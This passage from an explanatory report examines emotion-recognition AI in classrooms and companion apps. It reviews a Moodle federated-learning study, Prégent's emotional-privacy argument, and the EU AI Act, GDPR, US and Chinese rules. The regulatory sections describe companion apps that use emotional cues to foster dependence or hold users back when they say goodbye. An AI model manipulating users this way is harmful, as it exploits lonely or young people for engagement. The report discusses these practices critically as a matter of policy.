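If the camera improved lessons, the school couldn't offer pupils who refused it quite the same experience as those who agreed. It would have to choose between withholding the improvement from everyone and accepting some inequality. At present the school has no good evidence that the camera improves lessons, so a pupil who refuses should lose very little.

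The tutor should also show when the camera is on and ask for consent again if the company adds a new use. It shouldn't ask again after every refusal, because a pupil who has to say no each morning will eventually say yes to be left alone. Parents should get a separate request with the details about storage and the company's contracts, which a 13-year-old is unlikely to read.

### Images that stay on the laptop

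Some developers try to reduce the need for trust by processing images on the pupil's own device. *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments* (2025) describes one such system, built into the online learning platform Moodle at a university faculty in Ecuador. It used students' faces, voices and written work. The 150 students were aged 18 to 25, so the study did not involve children.

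Federated learning is a way of training a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Each student's device receives a copy of the model, adjusts it using that student's data, and sends back only the adjustments. A central server then averages them:

Δw = (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δwₙ) / n

Here Δw₁ is the first device's change to the model's internal numbers, and n is the number of devices. The server adds the average change to the shared model and sends out the new version. The researchers encrypted the changes on their way to the server.

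This protects students from some dangers. A thief who breaks into the server won't find webcam pictures, and the company can't sell images it never received. But other researchers have shown that the adjustments can sometimes reveal the data behind them. Encrypting the adjustments in transit doesn't prevent this if the server decrypts each student's adjustments before averaging them.

Local processing keeps a student's picture private, but the larger problem is that the system exists to tell somebody what the student feels. In the paper's sample screen, the teacher sees a forum post in which "Student 1" is overwhelmed by their workload, labelled "anxiety" with 92% confidence. A teacher who knows the class may recognise the writer, and the label is far more revealing than most pictures of a student at a laptop.

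The researchers state elsewhere that teachers see only overall patterns and that sensitive data never leaves the devices. Their analysis is hard to reconcile with this. One of their charts plots each student's grades against that student's main detected emotion, which requires someone to combine the two. They also say that authorised researchers may apply to use the study's dataset, which they describe as containing "sensitive emotional information". At least some of the emotion labels therefore seem to have left the devices, though the images may have stayed on them.

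The statements about consent are also hard to reconcile. According to the main text, all students gave explicit consent and could withdraw it and have their data deleted. According to the ethics statement, Ecuadorian rules did not require written consent, partly because the study did not access confidential personal data. Both statements could be true if students consented by, for example, clicking a button. But a label of anxiety attached to a student's grades is confidential personal data by any ordinary standard.

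Federated learning makes withdrawal harder because deleting a student's files does not remove what the shared model has already learned from them. The server has mixed that student's adjustments with everyone else's, and removing those adjustments properly may require retraining the model from an earlier version. The request for consent should mention this.

### The accuracy and the better grades

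The Moodle system had a precision of 87%, a recall of 85% and an F1 score of 86%. These figures are weak evidence of how well its cameras read faces, because the face model was designed to detect only two of the six states in the results, happiness and sadness. The system detected stress from the voice, and anxiety, frustration and motivation from text.

It's also unclear how well the labels matched the students' feelings. The models first learned from public datasets, including recordings of professional actors. Two educational psychologists reviewed 120 of the text classifications and agreed with the software about 85% of the time on happiness and motivation, and 70% to 73% of the time on harder cases such as frustration and anxiety. The study reports no comparison with what the students said they felt.

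The researchers also found that participation rose by 15% and average grades by 12% after the system was introduced. They compared one semester before with one semester after and describe no group that went without the system, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement it caused. Suppose the average grade rose 12%, from 70 to 78.4. If grades in a similar faculty without the system had risen from 70 to 77 over the same period, because of easier examinations or a new teacher, the system could account for only 1.4 points of the increase.

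Even if the effect was real, it might not have come from reading emotions accurately. As with AutoTutor, the system's encouraging messages might also have worked if sent at random moments. Teachers also used its reports of stress to adjust workloads during midterm exams, and lighter work could raise grades without students learning more.

The study's other evidence is a link between students' emotions and their results. Students whom the system labelled as motivated averaged 85.7%, and those labelled as frustrated averaged 64.4%. But doing badly is frustrating, so the grades may explain the emotions. Engagement was linked to participation partly because the software used students' activity on the platform to infer how engaged they were.

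The researchers acknowledge that they ran no significance tests and that the results don't establish a cause, but their conclusion describes a measurable impact. A better trial would randomly assign some classes to the system, some to encouraging messages at random times, and some to neither.

Its results on trust should be read with similar caution. The 42 students who filled in a questionnaire rated their confidence in the system's privacy at 4.4 out of 5 on average. Yet the researchers acknowledge, as a limitation, that they did not evaluate whether users thought the system preserved their privacy. The high rating would also mean less if the students believed no emotion data left their devices.

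### If the software were never wrong

Developers can respond to complaints about errors with better training, and to complaints about leaks by processing data locally. In the dissertation *Emotional privacy* (Leiden University, 2026), Alexandra Prégent asks what would still be objectionable about a system that read everyone's emotions perfectly.

Prégent's argument starts from the fact that people ordinarily have some control over how readable their feelings are. They hide some feelings, soften others and choose whom to confide in. Others often see through them, but both sides know that an expression is incomplete evidence. Prégent calls this control expressive discretion. It lets people present themselves as they wish and keep roles such as parent and employee apart. It also makes some social practices possible, including public apologies by officials who may not personally feel remorse.

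A perfect emotion reader would leave people unable to hide their feelings. For Prégent, the wrong is losing that ability, not having any single feeling exposed, so she doesn't count a blush or an unusually perceptive friend as a violation.

One of her examples is Marie, a surgeon in a bitter custody dispute, who arrives at work glad to concentrate on her operations. The hospital's system displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed" in front of her colleagues, suspends some of her authority and books her for a wellbeing interview. The system has read her feelings correctly, but she now has to explain her family life to her employer, and her colleagues no longer trust that she is as calm as she looks.

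A pupil whose parents are separating might be glad to spend six hours at school where nobody knows. A correct label of "sad" on a classroom screen would end that privacy, and the more accurate the camera, the less the pupil could do about it. Teachers also have reasons to hide their emotions. Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, describes a teacher who hides frustration so as not to discourage a struggling student. If the system displays that frustration, the student may be discouraged anyway, despite the teacher's kind intent.

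The philosopher Jesper Ryberg argued that if a neighbour watching the street from a window does not violate anyone's privacy, it is unclear why a security camera does. By the same reasoning, a camera that reads pupils' faces might seem to be merely a better observer than a teacher, who reads them all day. Prégent replies that a series of small improvements can eventually produce a different practice, as when mobile phones became pocket computers. Human reading depends on context and can be corrected, while a perfect system would be continuous and leave the person no room to negotiate.

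Her reply doesn't prove her point, because she defines a fully functional system as one that has already passed this turning point. It also doesn't show where the point lies for a particular camera. The Hangzhou classroom still offers some support. A teacher who sees a yawn can ignore it, forget it or ask kindly about it later, but the system there scored every pupil every 30 seconds and put the results on the wall, and the pupils changed their behaviour in response.

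Detecting emotions that people hide may also be justified in some cases. A child may hide distress because someone at home is hurting them, and an accurate system might be the first to notice. Prégent accepts that benefits can outweigh emotional privacy. Her own example is residential dementia care, where a system could detect pain or fear in people who can no longer describe it. Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) reports that she also thinks the technology could help some people recognise emotions.

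Her test is whether the benefit is serious enough and whether a less intrusive method would achieve it. She suggests that reading pupils' emotions in real time to monitor their engagement might fail this test, since schools have other ways to monitor it. For Marie, she recommends a private check instead of a public alert. A school worried about hidden distress could similarly start with a counsellor pupils trust. If it used software, a confidential message to that counsellor would expose a child much less than a score displayed on a wall.

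Prégent points out that consent usually covers a specific exchange of information at a particular time. This is her reply to an objection she takes seriously, that people who agree to a camera are using their control rather than losing it. Another of her characters, Alfred, chooses to wear glasses and a watch that monitor his stress. At a dinner with friends, his phone shows an "arousal spike" while a friend's spouse is talking, and two guests see it. He had agreed only to learn about his own stress, but his friends learned about an attraction he would never have mentioned.

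In a classroom, one pupil's consent can also affect the others. If 28 of 30 pupils let the teacher see their emotions, the other two may look as if they have something to hide. This can leave those two with less choice, even if each of the 28 chose freely.

Prégent concedes that perfect systems may never exist. She thinks her concept may still apply to imperfect ones if they make people's feelings more readable in ways that put pressure on how people express themselves. The case of the Hangzhou pupils suggests that a system can create this pressure without making feelings readable at all, as long as people believe it can read them.

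### Whose signature the law requires

When Sixth Tone reported on the Chinese schools in 2019, Hu said that no Chinese law regulated facial recognition or other biometric data. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent to process it.

The rules elsewhere differ in whom they protect and in whether they cover a reading of someone's mood that doesn't identify them.

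| Rules | Who has to agree | A mood reading that doesn't rely on recognising the face |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The child or a parent, depending on age, where consent is the legal basis | Personal data if it relates to an identifiable child; specially protected if it reveals something such as health |
| US Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule | A parent, for children under 13 | Covered when a company collects it with the child's name, image or another identifier |
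| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | The person or a legally authorised representative, in writing | Depends on whether the software scans the geometry of the face, and perhaps on whether the scan could identify someone |

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. For online services offered directly to children, a parent must give or authorise consent for a child under 16, though countries may set the limit as low as 13. Under the regulation, organisations should also not rely on consent where they have clear power over the person giving it.

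In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor after a school used facial recognition to register the attendance of 22 pupils for about three weeks. The families had consented, but the authority found the consent invalid because pupils depend on their school. The cameras identified pupils and did not read their emotions, but pupils would be just as dependent on a school that used emotion-reading cameras. A public school can sometimes rely on its official duties instead of consent, but it then has to show that the processing is necessary. Consent also can't override the EU's separate ban on most systems that infer emotions in schools.

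The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data only when an organisation uses it to identify someone. Hangzhou's system linked faces to individual pupils' scores, so its data would probably have qualified. Data from a webcam tutor that identifies the pupil by login and only measures their eyebrows might not. The tutor's readings would still be personal data, and they could qualify for special protection as health data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can qualify even if it reveals the protected information only indirectly. A record of a single frown is unlikely to count as health data, but months of labels such as "anxiety, 92%" might. The company would then need explicit consent or another of the law's narrow exceptions.

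The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule applies to commercial online services. The Federal Trade Commission amended it in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The amended rule covers biometric identifiers that can identify a person, such as facial templates and voiceprints. The Commission dropped an earlier proposal to include any data derived from a child's face or voice, which would have covered emotion readings more clearly. The rule already treated photographs and videos of a child as personal information. A tutor that uploads webcam video therefore needs a parent's consent, but one that analyses the video on the laptop and sends nothing back may not need it.

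The amended rule also requires separate consent before a company discloses a child's data to others, unless the service needs the disclosure to work. This matches the case for separate boxes in the tutor's request. However, the Commission has long allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf when the data is used only for education. The school that wants the tutor may therefore also be the one that consents to it, and the rule doesn't require anyone to ask the child.

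The 2008 Illinois law is stricter about paperwork. Before a private company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it has to explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The law exempts government agencies, which limits its use against public schools. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law doesn't cover face data that can't identify a person. That would exclude some emotion-reading software, even if it scans face geometry by, for example, tracking the corners of the mouth.

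These three laws mostly govern how a company obtains the data. General Comment 25, the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child's 2021 interpretation of children's rights online, addresses what the inference does to the child. It calls on countries to prohibit using emotional analytics to promote products to children. It also urges them to prohibit practices that manipulate or interfere with children's freedom of thought, and gives emotional analytics as an example. It says digital surveillance in schools should not be routine or take place without the child's knowledge, and the child should have a right to object.

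A general comment guides countries that have ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but it isn't binding in the way the convention is. The United States has not ratified the convention. It is also debatable how the comment applies to a tutor that notices confusion and slows down, since all teaching tries to influence what children think. The comment applies much more clearly to Niulanshan, where the school watched pupils every second and delayed telling them in case they objected.

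## The European ban on inferring emotions in schools, and China's duty to respond to distress

In the European Union, a school may not use cameras to infer whether its pupils are bored, anxious or happy, even if every family agrees. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned this since 2 February 2025. China's rules for companion apps, in force since 15 July 2026, require providers to respond when a user is in severe distress, so providers need some way to detect it.

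### When the European ban applies

The European ban covers selling an AI system that infers people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, putting one into service for this purpose, or using one there. It exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons. Both the company that supplies a system and the school that uses it can break the rule.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) say the ban applies only to inferences based on biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of moving. The ban's wording doesn't mention this requirement. The guidelines take it from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" and argue that the ban should have a similar scope. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

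What counts as biometric data is also disputed. The GDPR's definition covers only data that can identify a person. The AI Act's definition doesn't state that limit, so the Commission reads it more broadly. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, objects that under the Act's preamble the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If the court agreed, a webcam tutor that couldn't identify a pupil by face might fall outside the ban, even though the school would know from the login who the pupil was.

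### Detecting a smile and inferring happiness

The Act's preamble excludes software that detects an obvious expression or gesture, unless someone uses the result to infer an emotion. The Commission's example is a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile. The table applies this and other examples from the guidelines to a school.

| What the system does | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
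| Detects that a pupil is smiling | No | It records only an expression |
| Concludes that the pupil is happy | Yes | It infers an emotion from the face |
| Detects that a pupil is tired | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Infers interest and attention | Yes | The Commission reads "emotions" broadly |
| Tracks a pupil's eyes to catch cheating in an online exam | No | It infers no emotion |
| Uses the same eye tracking to detect anxiety | Yes | It infers an emotion from the eyes |
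| Infers emotion from what a pupil writes | No | The content of a text is not biometric data |
| Infers emotion from how a pupil types | Yes | Typing rhythm is biometric data |

The face-aware tutor built by Feng and colleagues would probably be illegal in a school, even though it splits the work between two programs. Its face software outputs only movements, such as knitted brows, which would be outside the ban on their own. But the language model then uses those movements to judge whether the student is confused. The preamble doesn't list confusion as an emotion, but its list is not exhaustive, and confusion is close to the Commission's example of interest and attention.

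If Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School had been in the EU, the ban would clearly have covered its original cameras, which labelled pupils' faces as sad or angry. The revised version that the school described would hardly seem different to the pupils who had stopped yawning, but it is a harder legal case. It detects lying on a desk, which is a posture, and sleepiness, which is a physical state, and neither is an emotion. The ban may still apply if the school treats the resulting score as a measure of attention.

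Excluding text is the weakest part of the Commission's interpretation. If an EU university used the Moodle system tested in Ecuador, the ban would cover the emotions it infers from faces and voices, but not the "anxiety" label it gives a student's forum post, which could affect the student just as much. In the robot study, words also matched people's reports better than faces did, so the ban may leave out the more revealing source.

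The setting can also decide whether the same product is legal. The ban doesn't apply to someone who chooses to use an emotion-reading language app at home, but it does apply if a school requires its students to use the app. It covers applicants and students of any age, online or in person. One sign that a provider is an educational institution is that it can award a certificate, so a commercial tutoring service that awards none may fall outside the ban. A child whose parents buy the webcam tutor would then have less protection than a child whose school assigns it.

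The scope of the ban remains unclear in some cases. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether it covers products with emotion detection as only a secondary feature, such as meeting software that mainly transcribes speech. The Forum also finds no clear distinction between emotions and intentions, such as a student's intention to drop out. The Dutch data protection authority interprets the ban as covering both.

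### Medical and safety exceptions

A school may use emotion recognition to assist autistic students, for example by helping them understand other people's emotions, or to make lessons more accessible to blind or deaf students. Systems used for therapy must be medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft.

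The Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. A school could use the system only if it had an explicit need for it and had checked whether a less intrusive method would work. It would also have to limit how long it used the system and on whom, and it couldn't use the data for anything else.

General monitoring of wellbeing fails these tests. According to the guidelines, a system intended to detect depression or burnout in a school stays banned. A school therefore can't install cameras to look for pupils who are hiding distress, although finding those pupils is one of the better arguments for such cameras. It is less clear whether the ban covers detecting suicidal intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that it might, but the safety exception exists to protect life.

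### When influence becomes illegal

Outside schools and workplaces, the Act allows emotion recognition but restricts what companies do with it. Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The company doesn't have to intend the harm, and the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data.

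One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. Most of the replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues collected are far milder. A line that keeps someone chatting for another minute would not cause significant harm by itself. But the guidelines count harm that accumulates, so the same line might cause significant harm if repeated every night to someone who is losing sleep and friends. That harm would be hard to prove, since Kirk and colleagues detected no harm to mental health from warm chatbots within a month.

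Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Children are covered because of their age, and the Commission accepts that harm which is minor for most adults can be significant for a child. Temporary sadness isn't a listed vulnerability, so if an app waited for an adult to look sad before selling them something, a regulator would probably have to rely on the manipulation ban instead. The Commission confirms in its guidelines that using emotion recognition to choose advertisements for customers, for example on "intelligent billboards", isn't banned in itself.

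### What applies now

| Rule in the AI Act | Date it began or will begin to apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on emotion inference in schools and workplaces, harmful manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 |
| Enforcement of those bans by national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition that the Act permits | 2 December 2027 |

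The organisation that uses the system has a duty to inform people that emotion recognition is operating. The high-risk duties fall mainly on the developer and include managing risks, documenting how the system works, testing its accuracy and allowing for human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, had postponed them. Until December 2027, a company can sell a companion app that reads faces without meeting the high-risk duties.

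Fines for breaking one of the bans can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the limit is €70 million. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000. Each country decides whether to fine public bodies, so a state school might not be fined even where its supplier could be.

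The Future of Privacy Forum confirms that national authorities can now enforce the bans, but its analysis of emotion recognition cites no decision made under them. An authority may still have acted, since investigations often begin in private. Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* reports that the Commission has restated the school ban in its updated guidelines for teachers.

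The think tank's example of enforcement, a 2022 decision by Hungary's data protection authority, predates the AI Act. The authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotions in voices on its customer-service calls. It fined the bank 250 million forints and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The authority emphasised that employees are in a weak position to object, which is also the main reason for the AI Act's ban. It treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and didn't explicitly class it as biometric.

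Under the Commission's guidelines, the newer ban prohibits a call centre from tracking its employees' anger but not its customers'. The Hungarian order covered both, so general privacy law remains important for people outside the Act's two protected settings.

### China's rules for companions

China's measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public continuous emotional interaction. They apply whether the service uses text, images, sound or video. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, contains all 32 articles.

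Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) lists education among the services that the measures exclude, but the text of the measures excludes customer service, work assistants, education and similar services only if they don't involve continuous emotional interaction. A program that marks fractions is excluded, but a tutor with a name and a personality that asks every evening how the pupil is feeling may not be.

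Providers may not pander to users so much that users become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. They may not psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They also may not aim for the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or make them dependent. Unlike the EU's manipulation ban, these rules don't require proof of significant harm.

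When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking, or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to hold the user back. This should cover most of the farewell tactics in the study by De Freitas and colleagues, as long as a casual goodbye counts as a request to leave. It wouldn't cover an earlier appeal to stay, triggered when a camera first detected the user looking away, though the rule against inducing dependence might.

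A provider's duties towards users in distress depend on how serious the situation is. If the provider discovers extreme emotional swings, its service must produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If a user is clearly about to attempt suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it collects when users register.

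Providers must also remind users that they are dealing with AI, with a pop-up if a user seems to be becoming dependent. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users of the time, which doesn't require sensing emotions.

The measures ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, 2026). Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other companion services. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a mode that lets parents receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block characters and limit spending.

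The fines are small by European standards. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a service to close, which would be a much bigger threat to a large company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance and Alibaba were withdrawing user-created agents from their Doubao and Qwen apps before the rules took effect. Users attached to one of those agents would have lost it.

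### What changed from the draft

On 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published a draft that went further by requiring providers to be able to recognise users' states and assess their emotions and degree of dependence, while protecting their privacy.

| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions and dependence | Providers assess both and intervene in extreme cases | Providers identify safety risks and act on extreme emotions or dependence that they discover |
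| Explicit talk of suicide | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Long sessions | A pop-up after two hours suggests a pause | A reminder every two hours tells users to watch the time |
| Minors | Companionship requires a guardian's explicit consent | Virtual partners and relatives are banned, and other services need parental consent for under-14s |
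| Older people | Services may not imitate their relatives | The measures contain no such ban |

Neither the draft nor the final text requires a camera, but the draft's duty to assess everyone's emotions might have meant keeping a running estimate of every user's mood. The final text removes that duty, so a provider could concentrate on signs of danger, such as a user writing that they want to die.

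The final measures still require some inference, because a provider can't discover extreme emotions or dependence without looking for them in some way. It can't avoid the duty by not looking, because it must also identify safety risks promptly. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must submit a safety assessment that covers how they identify users in extreme situations. Xinhua's report that platforms must "detect emotional distress" goes slightly further than the text of the measures.

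Dropping the requirement that a human take over is harder to defend. A person could notice that the software had mistaken a song lyric for a threat of suicide, or that calling a violent parent would make things worse. The requirement may have been dropped because employing enough trained staff would be expensive, but the final text still allows providers to use them.

### The case for a ban and the case for sensing

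A school can forbid emotion sensing and still look after its pupils, because it has teachers and counsellors who can ask them how they are. Other reasons for a ban are pupils' weak position, their loss of privacy, and the software's poor reliability across cultures and situations, which the Act's preamble cites. A ban is also easier to check than a rule that allows sensing for good purposes, because an inspector can more easily find a camera than establish why the school uses it.

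Late at night, a companion app may be all a person has to talk to. A service that invites people to confide in it takes on some responsibility for what they tell it, just as a person would. Gabbo's cheerful reply to a sad child shows what can happen when a product encourages people to confide in it but isn't equipped to respond. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they "only wanted to chat with AI". If something is wrong, the first sign might come in such a child's conversations with the app.

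This argument supports noticing distress, but it doesn't support treating every reading as an emergency. Suppose an app has a million users, and 100 of them are in immediate danger. A detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

wrong flags = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

share of flags that are right = 90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Asking all 10,089 people a gentle question would do little harm, but phoning all their families would frighten thousands of people and teach users to hide their feelings. If the app phones only after an explicit statement, it might catch 60 of the 100 people in danger and wrongly flag one person in 10,000, or about 100 people. Then 60 of the 160 calls would be correct, but the app would miss the other 40 people in danger. These numbers are invented, but anyone designing a detector for a rare danger has to choose between missing more people and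 raising more false alarms.

The Chinese measures sensibly start with calming words and move to a call only when the danger is clear. Zhang Jiyu, a law scholar at Renmin University quoted by Xinhua, recommends the same order. A camera would add little at the second stage, because a sad face is far from clear evidence of a suicide attempt and much weaker evidence than a written plan.

The greater danger of mandatory sensing is that a company could use the results for its own benefit. A provider could use a list of users who are becoming dependent to warn them, but also to identify which of them would be easiest to keep. China's measures forbid providers from making dependence a goal, and they restrict sharing conversations with third parties and training models on sensitive data. They don't specifically bar a provider from using its distress readings to improve retention, although China's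 general privacy law limits the reuse of personal data. It would be useful to add the European Commission's rule for medical and safety systems, which forbids using the data for any other purpose.

Better protection could require still more sensing. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Chinese measures for sorting vulnerable people by a single standard and propose also considering mental condition. This would help a depressed adult of 35, whom the rules for minors and older people don't cover. But the provider would first have to learn of the depression, by asking or by inferring it.

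The two laws conflict less than their aims suggest because they mostly apply to different settings. The EU permits emotion recognition in companion apps, and China's duties don't apply to a tutor that only teaches. Both laws would cover a wellbeing chatbot that a school gave its pupils. The EU would bar it from judging a pupil's mood from the face or tone of voice unless a narrow exception applied, while China would require it to respond to extreme distress. A version that responded only to what pupils wrote could comply with both.

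### Three systems under both laws

| System | EU AI Act | China's measures |
|---|---|---|
| School tutor that infers confusion through a webcam | Banned, even with consent | Outside if it only teaches; covered if it offers continuous emotional interaction |
| Text-only school tutor that infers confusion from answers | Outside the emotion ban; the manipulation and exploitation bans still apply | The same test as for the webcam tutor |
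| Companion app that reads faces | Allowed outside schools and workplaces; it must inform users, and high-risk duties follow in December 2027 | Covered; it must respond to distress, let users leave and refuse minors a virtual partner |

China's companion measures may not cover a webcam tutor in a school, but other rules could apply. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes separate measures from March 2026 that require ethics committees for AI work that may pose ethical risks, and expert review for some high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.

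Both approaches leave a gap for the text-only tutor. Suppose a pupil stops halfway through an equation and types that they don't want to be alive any more. The EU's emotion ban wouldn't stop the tutor from responding, but it wouldn't require it to either. China's duty to contact a guardian wouldn't apply if the tutor only taught mathematics. A school that buys such a tutor should therefore specify in the contract what the tutor tells the pupil and which adult it alerts.
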